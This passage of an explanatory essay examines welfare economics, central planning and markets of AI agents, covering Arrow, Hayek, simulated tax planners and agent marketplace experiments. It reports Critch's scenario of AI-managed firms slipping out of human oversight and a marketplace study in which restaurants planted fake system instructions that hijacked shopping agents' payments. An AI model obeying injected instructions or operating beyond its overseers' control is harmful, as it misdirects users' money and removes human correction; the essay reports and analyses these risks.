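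Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, lists the exceptions: externalities (effects on people outside the deal, such as lorry fumes), public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. These are common. Stiglitz, in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics*, discusses his and Bruce Greenwald's proof that, in economies with imperfect information and missing markets, even a government that knew no more than the traders could generally improve on the outcome.

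Efficiency also leaves open who gets what. An economy in which one household owns everything is efficient, because nobody else can gain without that household losing. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved a more informative result. A competitive equilibrium maximises

a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility of household i, a number for how well its purchases satisfy its wants. The weight aᵢ is one divided by the household's marginal utility of income, which is how much one more pound would add to its utility.

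Suppose another pound would add 0.1 to a poor household's utility and 0.01 to a rich one's. A planner who counted them equally would move money to the poor household. If the planner multiplied the poor household's utility by 10 and the rich one's by 100, another pound would count for 1 in either household, and the planner would have no reason to move money. The market doesn't move it either, so these weights match the market's outcome.

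Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of income, so a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to everyone. An extra pound then raises a household's utility by one divided by its income, and the household's weight equals its income. Households with incomes of £90 and £10 have weights of 9 to 1.

Suppose a new depot would raise the richer household's income by 1 per cent and cut the poorer one's by 5 per cent. If the two households count equally, the loss is about five times the gain. With weights of 9 to 1 in favour of the richer household, the gain counts for 9 and the loss for 5, so the depot looks worth building. Adding up the money gives the same answer, since the richer household gains 90p and the poorer one loses 50p.

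Anyone who judges a policy by what people would pay for it is therefore using something like these weights, perhaps without realising it. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), the economist Elizabeth Stanton describes climate models that use them explicitly. Without the weights, maximising global welfare in these models would mean equalising incomes between regions. The weights prevent this by holding the existing distribution fixed, and Stanton says hardly any of the models' users know about them. McAllester's automated economy also uses something like these weights, because it values each good at what people pay for it.

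This weighted sum changes whenever incomes do, so it would be misleading to call it the market's goal. Suppose the richer household wants only windows, the poorer one wants only doors, and a batch of either takes the same amount of labour and no other inputs. Nine-tenths of the labour goes into windows. If the households swap incomes, nine-tenths goes into doors, even though the workshop, the workers and everyone's tastes haven't changed.

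The ratio of 9 to 1 also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Someone who accepts that assumption and thinks the market's outcome is best must believe either that the richer household's utility matters nine times as much as the poorer one's, or that something other than utility determines which outcome is best, such as a right to keep what one has earned.

### Wants and interests

Even with equal incomes, the weighted sum includes only what people choose to buy. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* gives the example of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma marketed by playing down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it, pharmacies kept filling the prescriptions, and the consulting firm McKinsey proposed paying distributors a rebate for customers who overdosed. Each could profit from selling something people would pay for, so they did not need to conspire.

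A reader of the essay replied that the market had worked as designed and that the fault was in consumers' desires, which often conflict with their interests. This is partly right, but patients who believed Purdue's marketing were also badly informed, and imperfect information is one of Blaug's exceptions. The developer of an AI agent that shops for its owner faces the same problem, and has to decide whether the agent should buy what the owner asks for or question a purchase that looks harmful. The economy's implicit goal depends on that decision.

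### Transfers and what they require

A government that objects to weights of 9 to 1 can change them without replacing the market. Under the second welfare theorem, any efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if the government first moves the right amounts of money or property between households. In the example, it would move £40 from the richer household to the poorer one, leaving both with £50 and equal weights. Traders would then find the new prices themselves. In 1942, Lange became the first to pair the two theorems, and he suggested that an elected congress could judge between people's claims.

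The second theorem assumes there are no economies of scale like those at the cement works. It also requires lump-sum transfers, meaning that nobody can change the amount they pay or receive by behaving differently.

Suppose the two incomes are wages, and the government takes £40 from anyone who earns £90 and gives £40 to anyone who earns £10. The better-paid worker keeps £50. She would also end up with £50 if she cut her hours to a ninth and earned £10, so she has a good reason to do that, and then the government has no £40 to hand over. Lerner objected to Lange's dividend on similar grounds, because the dividend also depended on wages that people could change.

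The government would avoid the problem if it could base the transfer on what she is able to earn. But *Public Finance*, a textbook, explains that people can hide their ability and have reason to. A highly able person can pass for a less able one who works very long hours. Governments therefore tax income and accept some loss of output in exchange for a more equal distribution. This is why Stiglitz says that questions of fairness and efficiency cannot be separated, although the second theorem seems to allow it.

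Governments also redistribute by changing the prices of particular goods, such as by capping rents or taxing luxuries. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) proves that if people's tastes meet certain conditions, a government with a well-designed income tax should leave those prices alone. The conditions can fail, for example when people's purchases reveal something about their ability that their income does not.

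An AI agent's ability may be easier to observe than a worker's. An overseer with a copy of a haulier's agent could test it and tax the haulier on the ability it measured, and the haulier could not reduce the tax by using the agent less. But the haulier could submit a weaker version for testing. The overseer would also have to judge how much of the haulier's income came from the agent rather than from its lorries and customers.

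### Equal budgets for AI agents

Starting everyone with the same budget avoids the need to measure ability. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each user the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to data and priority in a queue. The proposal draws on an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised to model a fair division of resources.

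Suppose an auction offers 100 hours of computing and ten priority slots to two users with 100 credits each. Prices settle at 1 credit an hour and 10 credits a slot. One user has a large calculation to run and buys 80 hours and two slots. The other has urgent errands and buys 20 hours and eight slots. Each spends all 100 credits, and everything is sold.

Under Dworkin's envy test, a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. The auction passes because both users had the same budget and faced the same prices, so either could have bought what the other did. The result still reflects what each of them wanted.

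The test can fail if one agent bargains better. Suppose instead that both users want 50 hours and five slots, but one agent times its bids well and pays 70 credits while the other pays 100. Both users get the same resources, but the first has 30 credits left, so the second would rather swap. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and early experiments suggest that stronger agents get better deals.

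They also mention that more capable agents may make better use of what they buy, which the envy test cannot detect. If one user's agent needs only half as much computing as another's for the same job, the two users can have identical bundles, and so no reason for envy, while the first gets twice as much done. The proposal equalises budgets but leaves the agents out of the auction. A platform could give everyone the same agent, though that might reduce the variety of ideas that discovery depends on.

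The budgets also have to stay equal. If users can buy credits with pounds, the household with £90 can outbid the one with £10, and the old weights return. If a user can register ten agents under false names, he collects ten budgets. People who don't want an agent or can't get one receive nothing unless somebody represents them.

Within these limits, the auction is a good way to divide a fixed pool of resources among people who agree they have equal claims to it. Someone must still decide what goes into the pool and whether equal claims are right.

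### How a group ranks its options

Suppose the city has to decide whether to spend the money from its lorry charge on buses, parks or a tax cut. Its voters form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | buses | parks | tax cut |
| Families | parks | tax cut | buses |
| Shopkeepers | tax cut | buses | parks |

Two of the city's three groups prefer buses to parks, two prefer parks to a tax cut, and two prefer a tax cut to buses. Every option loses to another, so majority voting gives the city no best choice. If the city votes on two options at a time, the result depends on the order. A chair who wants buses can hold the vote between parks and the tax cut first. Parks win that vote and then lose to buses.

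Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule fully escapes this kind of trouble. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
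- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A rule that also takes account of how strongly people feel can meet the other conditions, provided there is a common scale for comparing the strength of their feelings. Clarke's tax uses pounds as the scale, but a household with £90 can offer far more than one with £10 for a project that matters equally to both, so richer households get more weight, as they do in a market. An overseer who measured satisfaction directly would have to decide how to compare one person's with another's.

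Choosing is much easier if the city votes only on the size of its charge, because people's preferences then probably lie along a single scale. Suppose three voters favour £20, £50 and £80, and each prefers charges closer to their own figure. A majority then prefers £50 to any other amount. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent answer whenever preferences have this shape. Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem mainly when a group must rank many different kinds of options, as a planner must.

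### Hayek on agreement about ends

Hayek had made a related argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). A planner who directs all production has to decide how much each need matters relative to the others. Hayek thought this would require a complete ethical code that ranked everyone's needs, and that no free society has one. People can agree that there should be a plan while disagreeing about what it should contain. He compared them to people who agree to travel together without agreeing on a destination, and who may end up on a journey most of them do not want.

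In his account, an elected assembly cannot settle thousands of these choices by majority vote, and a plan that compromises on each part separately may not fit together. The assembly therefore hands the decisions to officials, who have to impose their own values because voters have not supplied any. Shalizi's planner would have to do the same for millions of goods, deciding, for example, how many towels a nappy is worth.

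An overseer that sets a few limits needs far less agreement. Parents may want cleaner air for their children, hospital managers may want fewer asthma patients, and cyclists may dislike fumes. They can all support the same limit on pollution without sharing a view of what the economy is for. Hayek accepted many such measures, including bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. He also recognised that prices do not account for the harm from smoke. His argument is against detailed planning and gives little reason to oppose a charge on lorries.

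But even a limit on pollution favours some people over others, and limits can conflict. If the city can't satisfy all of them, someone has to trade one against another. With five limits there are 10 pairs that might conflict, and with a hundred there are 4,950, so a city that keeps adding limits gradually takes on the planner's problem.

Changing what AI agents pursue requires more agreement than setting a pollution charge or cap. An agent that weighs pollution against cost, delay, safety and privacy does so in every decision, and its developer has to supply the trade-offs. Together, those trade-offs are much closer than a charge or cap to the ethical code that Hayek thought no free society could agree on.

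### How people could lose influence gradually

A group may choose its goal well and later want to change it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the power to do so even if no AI system ever rebels. According to the paper, people influence an economy or a state deliberately, by voting or boycotting a firm, and also because firms and governments need their work. The paper reports that labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century and that consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending.

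If AI does most of the work, wages no longer give people much say in what the economy produces. Suppose total income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. After automation, total income is 1,000 and workers receive 70. Workers have more money, but if influence over production is proportional to income, their share of it has fallen from 60 per cent to 7. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if workers had to bid for land and energy against AI firms and their owners, whose income has grown more than 23-fold. The cost of food and housing might then rise by more than the extra 10 workers receive.

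The government could make up the difference by taxing the owners, much as the second welfare theorem suggests. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to politics. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep those citizens educated, productive and willing to pay. One that lived on taxes from AI firms would have less reason to, and its citizens would depend on it for their income. Similarly, states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their people.

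Governments have also needed human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* makes the same point about firms, where an employee's conscience has sometimes been a check on harmful policies. AI systems that did these jobs exactly as instructed would remove that check.

In this account, competition keeps the process going. Firms and governments that insist on human control fall behind those that do not, and automated firms use their profits to influence policy and public opinion. This can happen even if each AI system does what its operator asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also conclude that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

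The argument does not establish how strong these pressures are. Norway became a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive easy revenue. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who lost their jobs partway through might use the votes they still had to interrupt it. Whether they acted in time would depend on how visible the loss was, and rapid economic growth could hide it.

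### Firms that nobody can redirect

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a more extreme scenario. Companies hand their management to AI systems, and those that automate fully make deals faster than the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they are self-sufficient. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they use up farmland, water and eventually oxygen.

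Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that this could happen only if the systems running the firms were misaligned. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why their owners would lose control of the result. If oxygen were running out, an AI that served people would work as hard to secure it as other systems worked to build factories. Christiano asked which decision such a system would get wrong.

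In Critch's answer, a board at first meets often with its AI chief executive and corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board accepts this because its rivals have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may forbid one.

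He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. This arithmetic matters only if small errors compound, and a system that still largely served its owners would have reason to correct them.

The two also disagreed about the cost of looking after people. Christiano thought it would be small enough for firms to pay and stay competitive. Critch agreed about the long run but thought that firms that didn't look after people might gain a decisive lead early on.

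Christiano's objection defeats the version of the story in which faithful systems somehow stop serving their owners. It is less effective against the story about the meetings, because in that story the owners give up control one step at a time, for reasons that make sense to each of them. Each firm gains by dropping the meetings, just as it can gain by polluting, so keeping them would take a binding rule or a lasting penalty.

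Even if Christiano is right, the people who keep control are the owners. An economy of perfectly aligned agents would serve each owner roughly in proportion to how much they could spend, and someone who owned nothing and could not find work would have hardly any influence except as a voter.

### Larger organisations, fewer directors

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is concerned with this kind of concentrated power. He divides jobs by whether people could do them from home during the Covid pandemic. Networkers could, taking in information over the internet and sending out documents, data and decisions. Caretakers had to be physically present to look after something or someone.

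In the nineteenth century, motors replaced human muscle, while electrical communication made human judgement more useful over long distances. Large organisations then needed many educated people to process information, and Myerson suggests that this new middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can replace these workers because they receive and deliver their work in digital form. Large firms and government departments would become cheaper to administer, so organisations could be bigger, with fewer people directing them. Myerson fears that this could undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

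Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also predicts larger firms, though for a different reason, but Goldfarb expects the same tools to help small businesses compete. Myerson's argument depends on which effect is stronger and on caretakers keeping their jobs, since capable robots would leave people with even less bargaining power. He calls all such predictions informed speculation.

As one remedy, he suggests taxing AI and spending the money on education. Employers who can use AI will pay less for human skill, so people have less reason to acquire it, and firms may prefer to train machines rather than people because machines cannot demand higher wages. The tax would be a form of steering, and the government would have to be able to impose it on the organisations that gain most from AI. A city can raise its lorry charge from £50 to £60 when hundreds of hauliers compete to serve it. If one company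 ran nearly all the lorries, its director could threaten to stop deliveries until the council withdrew the charge.

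## Simulated economies with a planner

In a simulation, researchers can test a planner and a market on the same economy, which no country has been able to do. They have also simulated economies in which a planner only steers, by setting taxes while workers decide how much to work. The planner usually does well in these studies, but much of the planner's success is often due to how the researchers built the simulation.

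### A planner and two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in randomly generated economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, 140 firms and a table of how much of each sector's product the others use. The planner estimates what consumers want, with an average error of about 3 per cent, and uses Leontief's equation to calculate how much each sector should make. It holds extra reserves of essential goods and tries to meet at least 94 per cent of demand for them.

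In the ordinary market, the program assigns each firm to a sector at random. Over ten rounds, prices rise where goods are short, and firms produce more where margins are higher. Prices are steadier in the augmented market, and goods from outside the firms equal 22 per cent of demand, compared with 10 per cent in the ordinary market.

A scoring function adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, using many random sets of weights. A lower score is better.

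| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, first 10 economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss, 5 new economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| Mean loss, 100 further economies | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |
| Essential demand unmet after a fuel shock | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner beat both markets in every economy. Fernández Salguero also had a program search for disruptions that would make the planner do worse than a market. It found none, but it ran for only 18 steps in each of five kinds of economy. In the closest case, where capacity was scarce, the planner's loss reached 96 per cent of the augmented market's under one set of weights.

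Fernández Salguero nevertheless concludes that the benchmark does not show planning to be better, because it favours the planner in ways that further runs cannot correct. A program that scatters 140 firms at random over 150 sectors will leave, on average, about 59 sectors without a firm. In one representative economy, 61 sectors (40.7 per cent) had none. No firm could move into an empty sector, however high the price rose, so the simulated market lacked the main way real markets end shortages.

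Only the planner uses the table of inputs, so firms can make doors without buying timber. This helps them, but they can't respond to what other sectors need.

The scoring function also counts everything a sector makes as if it reached consumers. In the earlier example of steel and electricity, consumers were to get 40 units of electricity, but the economy had to make 100 because steel used the other 60. In most of the benchmark's economies, a sector can make at most 45 per cent more than consumers want, which here would be 58 units. Steel would need 60, so consumers would get nothing, but the scoring function would record no shortage because 58 is more than 40.

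The program also sets rights violations under the planner to zero, whatever the planner does. The planner's priority for essential goods closely matches one of the main items in the score. The simulated markets had no rationing or emergency purchasing, both of which governments of market economies use. The large gap after the fuel shock is therefore evidence for giving essential goods priority, which a market economy can also do.

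Four of the five "new" economies are the same kinds as the first ten, and the fifth differs mainly in having higher demand in some sectors. The benchmark models invention only as a loss that grows with disruption, so neither side can discover anything. It therefore doesn't test Hayek's claim about competition.

### A river with a water authority

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) compares planning with steering in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine households along the river irrigate fields and catch fish in the lake where the river ends. Water that one household takes is lost to the farms downstream and to the fish.

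When the farmers were purely self-interested, all but the three furthest upstream were in debt within ten years. Shi and colleagues added a tax that rose with a farmer's own fields and a neighbour's. After 100 simulated years, the poorest household had 4,042 units of money and the richest 4,620, compared with −246 and 3,310 without the tax. A central authority that gave every household the same number of fields came second. Farming collapsed after the authority wrongly predicted how much water would flow into the river.

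The planner was weak because it forecast the flow from a 20-year average, and a better forecast might have changed the ranking. The taxed farmers also had an advantage, since a solver worked out their best choices from exact payoffs.

Shi and colleagues also tried changing the farmers' aims. They had language models play the farmers and told them to be altruistic, but the poorest household still ended in debt with all three models tested. A generous farmer still has to work out how much water the others need, whereas the tax puts an estimate of the harm to others into the farmer's own accounts.

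### How a simulated planner sets taxes

In simulations of income tax, the planner announces a schedule of rates, and workers adapt by changing how much they work. The planner then observes the effect on some measure of welfare and revises the schedule, much as Lange's board revised its prices. The planner has to wait until workers have finished adapting, because otherwise it judges the new schedule partly by habits formed under the old one.

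The usual benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra pound of income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the value society places on an extra pound for people in the top tax bracket, relative to an extra pound for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are spread. If the bracket starts at £100,000 and the people in it earn £200,000 on average, a is 200/(200 − 100), or 2. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep of each extra pound rises by 1 per cent. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 62 per cent, and an elasticity of 1 gives 29 per cent.

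### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained both the planner and the workers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In their main economy, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses over ten tax years. Workers differ in how much they earn from a house, and the planner cannot see these differences. The planner sets the tax rates each year, and the workers share the revenue equally.

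In a simpler economy, where each worker makes a single decision, the planner found almost the same tax schedule as Saez's formula. With four agents in the house-building economy, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on a measure of welfare that favours low earners, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a gain of 16 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. It also reported 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than with no taxes.

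Saez's formula fell short mainly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, so prices fell and the gatherers earned less. An economist using the tax records would have estimated an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With G and a as in the example above, the first value gives a tax rate of 31 per cent and the second gives 12 per cent. Zheng and colleagues used the better value, so their comparison favoured Saez's formula in this respect.

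The planner had a different advantage, having trained on about a billion samples from the economy in which the researchers then tested it. No government can rehearse a tax on that scale. The planner still came out ahead when high earners learned to cut their tax bills by shifting income between years. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's lead depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. Simulated builders cannot emigrate, for example.

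The planner set the highest tax rates on middle incomes, with lower rates just above and below. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules, so a government would have trouble defending them to taxpayers. They also warn against applying the results to any real economy.

### Planners that are language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for both the planner and 100 workers. The workers have biographies and skills based on American census data and choose their weekly hours. The models are not retrained, so the planner improves only by reading a record of earlier tax schedules and their results. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare when a tax year lasted 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it lasted 128, because workers needed about 120 steps to settle down.

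With seven tax brackets, the Saez schedule raised welfare by 114 per cent compared with American federal rates and the planner raised it by 93 per cent, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement on Saez. However, Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets, so they made the Saez schedule by varying the planner's own and keeping the best result. The comparison shows that the planner missed some gains, but not that Saez's method would have achieved them without starting from the planner's schedule.

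The gain of 93 per cent is also hard to interpret. A language model decides whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers the worker's welfare. One simulated entrepreneur was satisfied if he kept at least 65 cents of the next dollar he earned. Some of the gain may therefore come from tax schedules that fit the workers' opinions without making anyone richer or less tired.

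In one variant, the workers elected the planner. When there were only three workers, two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. The planner was given every household's income and wealth and told to build the society it considered best. In the later years, it scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity than Saez's formula, American tax rates or an economy without taxes. But the paper measured productivity as average wealth, so a household could raise its measured productivity just by spending less.

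Their Saez benchmark also looks wrong, since it taxed low incomes at higher rates than high ones. Their printed formula defines G as the share of people below a given income, but Saez defines it as the value society places on money for people above that income. A stronger response to taxes also raises the rate in their formula, when it should lower it as in Saez's. Beating this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the planner would beat Saez's actual formula.

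### Do simulated workers behave like workers?

A tax simulation is useful for human policy only if its workers respond to money roughly as people do. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested this with 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese lakeside town. The agents work shifts, shop and run businesses, and the researchers can trace every rupee.

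Twenty agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Almost two weeks later, they still had 96.7 per cent of the money. By two estimates, they had spent 3 to 4 per cent of it, compared with 20 to 50 per cent for human households. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because studies of people usually count spending over several months.

Money did not reach the workers through businesses either. Regmi and colleagues compared towns with few and many tourists. Increasing arrivals twelvefold raised business revenue 4.6-fold, because about 50 per cent more businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could be due to chance, and owners changed about 0.3 per cent of menu prices. The town's design may partly explain this, since every menu started with fixed prices and nothing prompted the owners to review them.

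Replacing one language model with another changed every outcome the researchers measured, and median wealth fell by 23 per cent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. A planner that sets good taxes for workers simulated by one model may therefore set bad ones for workers simulated by another, or for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found that markets of language-model traders approach equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all.

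If the aim is to steer AI agents, the simulated workers don't need to resemble people. They serve as samples of the agents an overseer would face, so they need to use the same models, instructions and tools as the agents in the real economy.

Some of the agents' habits would also make steering harder. The agents in the town kept trying to start conversations even though 94 to 97 per cent of their attempts failed, often with a message that they were already in too many. The theorems about steering assume that agents learn from their results, but an agent that ignores thousands of failures may also ignore a small payment.

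### Traffic with one planner or several

Even when an overseer can rely on a planner to route traffic, having one planner route all of it is not always best. In *When Competition Helps*, Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) prove this for firms that route self-driving cars between two towns, where the cars are free to refuse their routes.

Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the other is proportional to the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 60 minutes if everyone does and 30 if half do. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the variable road, so everyone needs 60 minutes. The average trip is shortest, at 45 minutes, when half the cars take each road. A firm can make this fair by giving each car the faster road every other day.

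But a car that ignores its instructions and takes the faster road every day needs only 30 minutes. To deter this, the firms can threaten to stop cooperating for some days and route their own cars selfishly. With four firms of equal size, selfish routing puts four-fifths of the traffic on the variable road, which then takes 48 minutes. This is longer than the 45-minute average, so the threat can deter disobedience. With two equal firms, the variable road would take only 40 minutes, and a car would still save time by disobeying. A single firm can't make the threat, because it bears all the congestion itself and its own best choice is to keep the traffic evenly split.

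In general, the firms can sustain the best arrangement if each controls less than a quarter of the cars. They cannot if one firm controls more than half, or if there are only two firms. The proof assumes that each car's objective gives enough weight to future journeys and that no firm will punish others in a way that needlessly slows its own cars.

The conclusion changes if cars must follow the routes they are assigned. In the same two-road network, *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) finds that traffic splits between the roads in the best way only when one system controls every vehicle. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) proves, under its own assumptions, that traffic never becomes less efficient as a coordinated fleet grows. Whether a city should welcome one large fleet therefore depends partly on whether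 owners can override their cars.

### What a fair test would need

Fernández Salguero proposes a comparison in which planners and firms share the same technology. Firms would have to buy their timber and steel, and the planner would have to obtain them too. Only goods that reached consumers would count toward the score. Both sides would also have to pay for new factories and wait for them to open. Rights violations would result from each side's actions, such as spying on households or refusing to serve some of them.

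Both sides should also have to gather information in realistic ways. The planner in the benchmark receives an average of hidden local facts, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a centre could not collect. In a fairer test, households would know their own needs and firms would know their own machines. The planner would receive reports that might be late or false, while firms would learn from their sales and prices.

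Researchers could then swap rules between the two systems, running the market with a priority for essential goods and the planner without one. This would separate the effect of that rule from the effect of planning. An independent team should design the test economies after the competing programs are final, so that nobody can tune a program to them.

The tests should also run long enough to show slow changes. In the Nepalese town, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, so the distribution looked almost fixed. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks, and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26 weeks.

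Invention is the hardest part of an economy to include in a simulation. A programmer could hide a list of better production methods and make both planners and firms spend resources searching for them. This would show which side searches faster, but only among methods the programmer had thought of. Researchers could loosen this limit by having AI agents design real software or other products, but they would then need real customers to find out whether anybody wanted those products.

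## Experiments with markets of AI agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Most other experiments with markets of AI agents use invented buyers and sellers instead of real people, so that researchers can change the rules and rerun the same market. Several examine whether sellers' agents jointly keep prices high, and a few examine whether an overseer can stop them.

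### Trading for colleagues

In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. An agent then used the interview to post listings, haggle and close deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employee again.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. People then met to exchange the goods.

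Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four runs and estimated that Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

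The employees barely noticed a difference between deals made by Opus and Haiku agents. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results when shown both sets, a split that could easily be due to chance. This raises a difficulty for Dworkin's envy test, which relies on people to recognise when somebody else has done better.

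Some employees told their agents to be friendly and others to bargain hard. The agents could follow instructions on style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent haggled in character. Even so, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explains almost all of the gap.

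### Search, offers and manipulation

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market with invented customers. In one version, 100 customers' agents look for a meal among 300 Mexican restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer might want crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory, questions some of the restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. A meal is worth twice the average price of the dishes to her if it meets all her requirements, and nothing otherwise. Her gain is the meal's value minus what she pays, and consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains.

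When the directory returned the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when it used keyword search, though most commercial models still beat a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the amenities.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many the directory listed.

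Part of the reason may be that agents tended to take the first offer. In tests with three competing offers, they chose the earliest 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the last rarely or never. A restaurant in such a market gains more by answering faster than by cutting its prices. The strongest models showed hardly any preference for results at the top of a search list, so the bias seems to come from the order in which offers arrive. A platform might therefore restore price competition by holding offers back and delivering them together.

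Bansal and colleagues also had restaurants put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, some spread rumours of food poisoning at rivals, and some included text that posed as a system instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them all. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the restaurant that had planted them. This is a problem for an overseer who hopes to steer agents with written instructions, because agents that readily obey those may also obey fake ones.

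### Agents that hire one another

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) set up a labour market with 25 agents, five from each of five models. Each agent receives tasks such as analysing data or editing documents, and has to hire another agent to do them. It can also bid for other agents' tasks. The hiring agent must pay at least half the agreed price, but can inspect the work before deciding whether to pay the rest. Every six rounds, the program removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

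When agents traded tasks, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when agents did their own. Wealth was also more equal. But agents underpaid for 14 per cent of adequate work, and their payments for mediocre work had little to do with its quality. Agents also used so many tokens on bidding, choosing and assessing that single-task contracts were not worth making, so each contract covered ten tasks.

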